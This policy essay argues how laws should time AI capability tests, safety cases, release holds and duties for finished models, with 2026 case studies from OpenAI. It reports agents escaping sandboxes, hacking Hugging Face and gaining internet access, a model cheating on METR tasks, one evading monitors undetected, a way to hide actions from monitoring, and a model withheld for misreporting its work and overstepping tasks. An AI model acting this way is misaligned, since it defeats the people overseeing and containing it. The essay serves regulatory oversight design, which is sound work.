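A margin works only if progress is fairly steady. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change within a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's spacing between tests potentially unsafe and OpenAI's wiser, if OpenAI could keep to it. In-context learning is only one general ability, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous abilities emerge. Still, a margin based on past progress would not cover a sudden jump, and more closely spaced tests would at least limit how long the jump went unnoticed.

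Anthropic's policy of May 2025 still used a fourfold step in effective compute, while OpenAI now describes its rules by stages. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. Stages are easier to identify than steps in effective compute. But a review at the end of a stage can't limit how much training takes place within it, so a law should also require tests during each stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three companies' policies, describes testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as typical.

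### Why a checkpoint can understate the finished model

Towards the end of a run, most training recipes lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. While the updates are large, the weights keep overshooting their best values. Smaller updates let them settle, and the loss drops. A checkpoint saved before this drop can therefore look weaker than its training would suggest.

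The size of the effect varies. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that a final phase with a falling learning rate and specially chosen data improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24 percent on school mathematics and 6.4 percent on harder problems. The improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the learning rate and the data, so it is a poor basis for a fixed correction. Testers can avoid the problem by briefly training the copy at a falling learning rate before testing it.

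Post-training usually matters more than the gap between tests. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. After post-training, a checkpoint with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training might perform like a model pre-trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That difference is larger than a twofold or fourfold gap between tests, so frequent tests of checkpoints without post-training would give false reassurance. The estimates also predate most of today's reinforcement learning. To account for post-training, OpenAI's early framework required testers to fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities before evaluating it both with and without its safeguards.

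Testing schedules based on total compute can also miss gains from reinforcement learning. The imaginary company's reinforcement-learning phase raised its total compute by only a third but brought most of the gain in programming. A rule that required a test at every doubling might not require any during that phase.

The law should therefore count the compute in each phase separately. Even then, fourfold steps in compute are too large. On Khatri and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, with a steepness of 2, quadrupling the compute can take a model from 20 to 80 percent of its possible gain.

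Tools and extra computing time can raise a finished model's performance without more training. If a model completes a task in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who lets it try 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A tester who allowed one attempt would probably record a failure.

The Code's elicitation standard requires testers in a full evaluation to match the tools and working methods the provider expects for the model, as well as the skill of likely misusers. The Code also lists new tools, more inference compute and further post-training among the reasons to update the report on a model. A provider that makes such a change deliberately must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. These rules are sound, but the lighter tests during training are exempt from the elicitation standard, so a low score on one of them is weak evidence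 that a model lacks an ability.

The blogger Zvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no group of testers can elicit everything that internet users eventually will, so developers need to set their thresholds with that in mind. Models may also perform below their ability when tested. A high score should therefore count for more than a low one, because it shows that the model can do the task, whereas a low score may only reflect a poor test.

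### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold longer while the company used smaller runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

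New evidence about a model also changed the rules for working on it. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on models that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI then extended its live monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Nobody had to predict Astra's abilities before training it, and the duties tightened before release, as they should under a checkpoint rule.

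The monitoring programs examine the model's activity as it produces each word fragment and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is about 0.05 percent of a 90-day run, so the overshoot is far smaller than with periodic tests. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used for the inference that the company monitors.

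But monitoring detects only what a model does during training, so it would miss a model's ability to break into a bank if the model never had a reason to try. Checkpoint tests look for such abilities directly, so a developer needs both.

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

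Incidents prompted both pauses, although the evidence about Astra contributed to the first. Neither pause resulted from a scheduled checkpoint test with a trigger fixed in advance, so they are weak evidence of how early such a test would have given warning. They do weaken the objection that a frontier run is too expensive to interrupt.

### A safety case for continuing a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the second pause, proposes a more regular procedure, in which a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical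 industries use safety cases, and OpenAI applies the idea to training. It calls the full standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to understand.

The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. In a written dissent, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan to immediately pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

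Some of the guidelines would work without anyone's judgement. For example, the run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. The developer also keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents did, which would help a regulator as much as the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They also leave out pre-training.

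In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomes the veto but would extend it to the board and technical staff so that it doesn't rest with only one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even when the safeguards stop it. This would be a good rule for a statute, because an authority that hears only about successful escapes learns of a problem after containment has failed. Zvi doubts that even the complete list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

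Unlike a numerical trigger, a safety case can cover dangers that nobody has designed a test for. But a persuasive document is harder to check than a score, and the people judging it work for the company that wants to continue. A law could require developers to submit a safety case once a model reaches a certain score, and have an outside body decide whether the case is good enough. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. A competitor without such requirements could release sooner, which is an argument for imposing the same duty on every developer.

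### Choosing when to test

A developer that sets its own test dates can choose times when the results will be low. It could hold the last test just before the learning rate falls, or on the day before reinforcement learning begins. If the law requires a test every month, the developer can rent five times as many chips between two tests and do five months' training in one. If the law bases test dates on compute alone, a phase that uses little compute can go untested. A test should therefore be due when compute has grown by a set amount, after a set number of weeks, or when the training phase changes, whichever comes first. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early policies included part of this rule, since both also called for tests every three months to catch progress from fine-tuning.

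Unannounced tests would make it harder for a company to exploit the timing of tests. Suppose a company holds its last scheduled test when 70 percent of the run is complete, and the model crosses the trigger soon afterwards. If an authority also tests at five moments chosen at random over the whole run, the chance that at least one falls in the final 30 percent is 83 percent. With only one random test, it is 30 percent. Random tests should supplement the schedule instead of replacing it, because they could by chance leave a long gap.

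The authority could avoid sending inspectors on the day by requiring the company to save checkpoints at short intervals, then naming the one it wants to test. For a model with 120 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a copy of the weights takes 240 gigabytes, so a hundred copies would fit on one large hard drive. When saving each file, the company would send the authority a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that the company couldn't substitute a weaker version later. Saved checkpoints are targets for theft, so they need the same protection as the main model.

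A developer can choose the result more subtly by repeating a test and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true score is 52, the trigger is 50 and a single test has a standard deviation of 3 points. The model has about a 25 percent chance of scoring below 50 on one test, but the chance that the lowest of three scores is below 50 is about 58 percent. The developer should have to register each test before running it and submit every result.

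### Choosing the stage and the tester

A developer can also choose which version of its model to treat as the one that needs testing. It might test the pre-trained model thoroughly, then describe months of reinforcement learning as product tuning. The law's definition of training should cover every phase that changes the weights, with tests before and after each phase and more tests during long ones.

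A model that fails a release test may go back into training. After internal tests, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at staying within its permitted tasks. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, the company hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. That may be the right way to correct the faults, but testing is still needed after the release is cancelled. A law that required tests only for models about to be released would not cover these weights until the next release candidate.

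The choice of tester matters most when the result is close to the trigger. Under the Code of Practice, the provider's own staff can run all the lighter tests. The provider must involve outside evaluators only in full assessments, and not even then if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. If it can't find any, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The provider also selects the outside evaluators, who may hope for more work from it.

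Outsiders can find what a company has missed. In a 2026 pilot review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including a method that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. Evaluators should therefore have the right to return and test repairs before a paused run resumes.

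An authority could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers, so that no company could reward a lenient tester. The evaluators would need the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power, and time to prepare their tests. The Code already requires all of these for full assessments. The Code also forbids providers from storing or analysing the questions and answers from outside evaluations without permission. That rule should also apply to tests during the run, because a company that knows the questions can train the next checkpoint to answer them.

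## What can duties imposed after the result is known still achieve?

Once training is over, a legislature can no longer require notice or permission for the run, but it can still regulate what happens to the finished model. Opponents may call such rules retroactive, a word with three meanings that the law treats differently.

### Three meanings of "retroactive"

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, when no law restricts it, and a statute takes effect in July. If the statute requires the company to encrypt the weights from July, it imposes a new duty on the company for an existing model. If it also makes the company liable for not having encrypted them since March, it backdates the duty. If it imprisons the managers for training the model, it punishes conduct that was lawful at the time.

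The US Constitution's ex post facto clauses, one for Congress and one for the states, forbid retroactive punishment. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court confined the ban to criminal laws, including those that increase the penalty for an earlier crime. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbid convicting people of acts that were not offences at the time, or giving them a heavier penalty than the law then allowed.

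Calling a penalty civil isn't enough to exempt it from these limits. American courts ask whether the law is so punitive in purpose or effect that it amounts to punishment. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court let Alaska register sex offenders whose convictions predated its registration law, because it considered registration a civil measure. The European Court of Human Rights also looks at substance, and in *Welch v. United Kingdom* (1995) it treated the confiscation of a drug dealer's proceeds as a penalty. Courts could well take the same view of the AI Act's largest fines, so raising the maximum for past breaches would be risky.

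New duties on existing models are usually lawful because they govern what the owner does from now on. Georgia once banned the possession of alcohol, including bottles that people had bought legally before the ban. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court held that the law punished people for keeping the alcohol after the ban, not for buying it earlier. By the same reasoning, a legislature could make it an offence to run a dangerous model after a stated date, no matter when the developer trained it.

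The model's owner might instead demand compensation for lost property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim from traders who could no longer sell old objects containing eagle feathers, partly because the traders could still keep the objects. An order restricting a model's use is therefore easier to defend than an order to delete it.

Backdated duties are harder to judge, because a company cannot now meet a duty to have encrypted a file last March. If the law already required encryption then, and the company could have known that it applied, an authority that holds the company to the March date is only enforcing the law. If the law came later, the company never had a chance to comply. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that American courts presume Congress did not intend this kind of retroactive effect unless the statute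 is clear.

### Two starting dates in the AI Act

The European Union uses both immediate and backdated starting points. Under Article 52(4) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. According to the Commission's guidelines, the stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

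The duties start on a different date if the provider should have notified the Commission and did not. The Commission can designate that model too, but the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition.

Suppose two companies receive designation letters on 1 March. The first trained its model with 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Commission designated the model because of its capabilities, so the company's duties start that day. The second company's model passed 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 November, but the company didn't notify the Commission. Its duties started then, so it may already have breached them for four months, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to notify. This difference is fair because the second company could count its own compute, while the first could not have known how the Commission would assess its model.

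The guidelines are less clear about a model that falls below the compute threshold but matches the best models in the world. One passage classifies a model automatically from the moment it has such capabilities, so the duties would start before anyone had compared it with its rivals. Yet the Commission does not expect the provider to notify it of such a model. The Commission should confirm that the duties for these models begin only when it designates them.

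A provider that disagrees with a designation under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and the European Commission's text of the article requires "objective, detailed and new reasons". AI companies can release a new version of a model well within that time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by late November Zvi had reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

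The EU gives large online platforms more time to adjust. When the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, they got four months to meet the extra requirements, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. Four months would be too long to leave a dangerous model's weights unprotected, but a newly designated provider can't produce a full risk assessment immediately. The AI Act would work better if it required security measures at once and allowed a few weeks for the assessment.

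### Models released before August 2025

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They also apply to models placed on the EU market before that date, but providers of those models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The extra time depends on when the provider released the model, so a company that had finished training a model but not yet released it did not get the extra time. If such a model was above the compute threshold and the company meant to sell it in the EU, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks of 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers that began on 2 August 2026, which include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

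Under the guidelines, providers of the older models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) paraphrases this as an exemption for anything technically or economically infeasible, which is broader than the original wording. Because the justification belongs in documents about copyright and data, the exemption gives little support to a provider that refuses to correct a dangerous ability.

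The two-year delay has a loophole because it covers an older model's whole lifecycle, including later training by the same provider. Under a literal reading, a provider could have released a model in July 2025, put it through a year of reinforcement learning and still had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could close the loophole by ending the delay for any model whose training compute the provider has substantially increased since the cut-off.

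### When did OpenAI know about Astra?

If a duty starts when a developer knows what its model can do, someone has to put a date on that knowledge. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it dated this conclusion to the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that the model met the threshold. Release began two days later, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix their vulnerabilities.

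Suppose a law had required OpenAI to notify an authority within two weeks of learning that a model was at the Critical level. If OpenAI learned this on 7 August, the notice would have been due on 21 August, well before the release. If it learned this only on 1 September, the notice would have been due on 15 September, when customers had already been using the model for 12 days.

OpenAI had good reasons to keep testing. Its definition of Critical includes being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and no single score can establish that. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software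 that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

All this took 25 days, and OpenAI alone decided when the evidence was sufficient. If a law's duties began only after the developer reached its final conclusion, the developer could choose when they began.

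OpenAI's policy avoids part of this problem. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August the company acted before it was certain, pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of these workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems.

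A statute could similarly require security measures once the developer can no longer rule out that the model has met the trigger, and more expensive duties once tests confirm that it has. This follows from the earlier calculation about forecasts, since needlessly encrypting a file costs far less than needlessly withdrawing a product.

### One model, several scores

A measured capability may not have a single value. The evaluators at METR estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat on some tasks. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

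| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a law imposed duties at a time horizon of 50 hours, the model would be below the trigger under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

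Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, varied with the software that connected the model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral setup and 99.9 percent with one called Provider Adapter, which rival developers cannot use. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. Regulators should use the neutral setup to compare companies, but when they are worried about misuse they should use the best setup a user could obtain, because an attacker would do the same.

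Rankings are no more stable, which matters in Europe because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166 on the research group Epoch AI's overall index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

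Even an undisputed score may not measure what the law is about. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate how well models handle real research, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. The problem may be growing. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

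Developers also correct their results. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI changed the model's health benchmark scores in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. Low scores need particular caution because a model may be underperforming deliberately. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could do this without the monitors noticing.

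A law can decide in advance who bears these uncertainties, though it can't remove them. It should name the test, the setup and how cheating is treated. If accepted methods still disagree, the highest result should be enough to require security measures and more testing, but an independent evaluator should have to confirm the finding before a ban or deletion. If an honest test understated the model's capabilities, the duties should start on the date the result is corrected.

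### What can an authority do with a finished model?

Securing the weights is the most urgent step and the easiest to reverse if the finding proves wrong. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and limited who could access them. It also required the model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. An authority could order the same measures within hours of a result, without deciding whether the model should ever be on the market.

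The next option is to restrict use. As long as the company runs the model on its own computers, it can remove functions, limit access or switch the model off. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Such restrictions can fail because the ability is still in the weights. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In normal use, additional filters would stop some of the 8.5 percent that succeeded.

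An authority can also demand more tests, which is useful when the first results conflict. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if a provider's answers are insufficient. The Commission can then require safeguards or a recall.

Deletion is the strongest of these duties, and regulators have already ordered it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. But a deletion order is hard to check, because showing inspectors an empty disk does not prove that no other copy exists. The company also still has its code, data and experience. On the figures used earlier, repeating a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 H100 chips would take about 15 days and cost $14 million. A deletion order should therefore also forbid repeating the run. It should let the authority keep one sealed copy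 until any investigation ends, since the weights are evidence.

A recall order can stop the original developer from distributing a model and make respectable companies drop it, but it cannot retrieve published weights and has no effect on a criminal who already has the file. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download the 240 gigabytes of a 120-billion-parameter model in 32 minutes.

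An order also cannot undo the training. Engineers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it unlearn a subject, but others can sometimes restore the ability with a little fine-tuning. Other models may already have learned from its outputs. Researchers who saw what the method can do will remember it, even if the company deletes everything.

### Choosing not to look

As with forecasts, a duty that depends on what a developer knows gives the developer a reason not to find out. Suppose a light test suggests that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks. The developer could cancel the full test, describe the result as inconclusive and release the model, all without making a false statement. The clause on discovered runs in the MIRI draft treaty gives governments a similar reason not to look for such runs.

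American courts have a doctrine of wilful blindness, but it covers only part of this problem. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning it. The company that cancelled its test might meet both conditions, but one that never planned any cyber tests probably would not.

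Constructive knowledge, which the European notice rule already uses for compute, covers both companies. To apply it to capabilities, courts would need some idea of what reasonable developers test for. An earlier model's results can help. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cyber capability, one step below Critical, so a reasonable developer in its position would have tested a stronger successor for Critical capability.

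Compulsory testing is more predictable. The law would list the tests and require the developer to complete them within, say, three weeks of the end of training, even if it does not plan to release the model. If the developer misses the deadline, the law would presume that the model has met every trigger until tests show otherwise. The developer then gains nothing from not knowing the results, and the authority does not have to prove what anyone knew.

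Fines alone may not deter companies from skipping the tests. A company with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million under the AI Act. If it would earn €20 million by skipping the tests, the fine deters it only when the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. The AI Office has tried to raise that chance. Mätzler reports that it has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

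Honest developers need some protection, or they will treat every test as a legal risk. SB 1047's good-faith error clause would have protected developers whose predictions were wrong. A law on capability tests could similarly waive fines for a developer that promptly reports an unexpected result and secures the model.

### Delaying the finding and releasing first

A developer that does test can still delay concluding that a threshold has been crossed. It can order one more evaluation, wait for a committee or describe a clear result as preliminary. Some of this is good science, so a law should remove any advantage from waiting rather than punish the delay itself. The duties should therefore start with the first result that makes a crossing reasonably likely. Time-stamped test logs that the developer cannot alter would establish the date of that result.

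Early release is a greater danger because it can make the later duties useless. If a company publishes the weights on Monday and receives the test results on Friday, the authority has little left to secure. The remedy is a hold on release until the developer has finished the required tests, sent the results to the authority and then waited for a fixed period. With a two-week wait from the finding of 1 September, Astra's release could not have begun before 15 September.

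A hold costs money and delays useful products, including tools for the people who defend networks. Its length should therefore depend on how easily the company can reverse the release. A model that the company hosts itself could go to a few customers after a short hold, since the company can still withdraw it. Publishing the weights justifies a longer hold because the company can't take them back. The hold should also end automatically unless the authority finds a specific problem. Otherwise, companies would in effect need authorization to release a model, without the safeguards of an authorization system.

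A hold on release does not restrict internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Duties to secure and monitor a model should therefore apply from the first worrying result, even if its developer never releases it.

### Training before the deadline

A law that exempts models trained before a certain date gives companies a reason to finish training before then, and they usually have plenty of time. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than nine months after the governor signed it. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 H100 chips take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, so one cluster of that size could have completed nine such runs in that time.

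New York gives companies little reason to rush to finish training before the deadline, because its law covers a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, without exempting earlier training. A company that finishes in December will still be a frontier developer in January. In general, the best way for a legislature to deal with such a race is to attach the duties to keeping, using or selling the model after the deadline, so that the training date hardly matters. The ban on retroactive punishment allows this.

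Some extra time for older models is still reasonable, because their developers may lack records they were not required to keep. To avoid rewarding developers who rush to build models before the law applies, the legislature could limit the extension to models that existed when the bill was first published. It could also limit the extension to paperwork, since a company may need two years to reconstruct its data records but can encrypt the weights in a few days.

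A rule that applies only after training can't ban the run, so a legislature that wants to prevent certain runs has to act before companies can afford them. It can make the law take effect sooner after it passes, or impose a temporary limit while it debates the details. Both give companies less time to prepare, which is a serious drawback if the rules are complicated.

### Liability for the harm

Liability does not depend on when the developer learned about a model's ability. If the model causes damage, the developer pays, whether it tested the model early, late or never. A legislature could impose strict liability on developers that skipped a required test, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

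Liability can also reach models that predate the law, because the harm occurs after the law is enacted. The US Supreme Court went further in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), letting Congress make coal companies compensate sick miners who had left the industry before the law existed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it struck down a severe obligation to pay for retired miners' health care, as applied to a company that had stopped mining coal decades earlier. A law limited to harm after its enactment would be much safer from constitutional challenge.

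Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst harms, which may exceed anything a developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage but save the company only $5 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, though insurers may refuse to cover such large and unfamiliar risks. Liability still gives developers a good reason to test early and release carefully when the possible harms are smaller, but the law also needs compulsory tests and a hold on release to deal with catastrophic ones.
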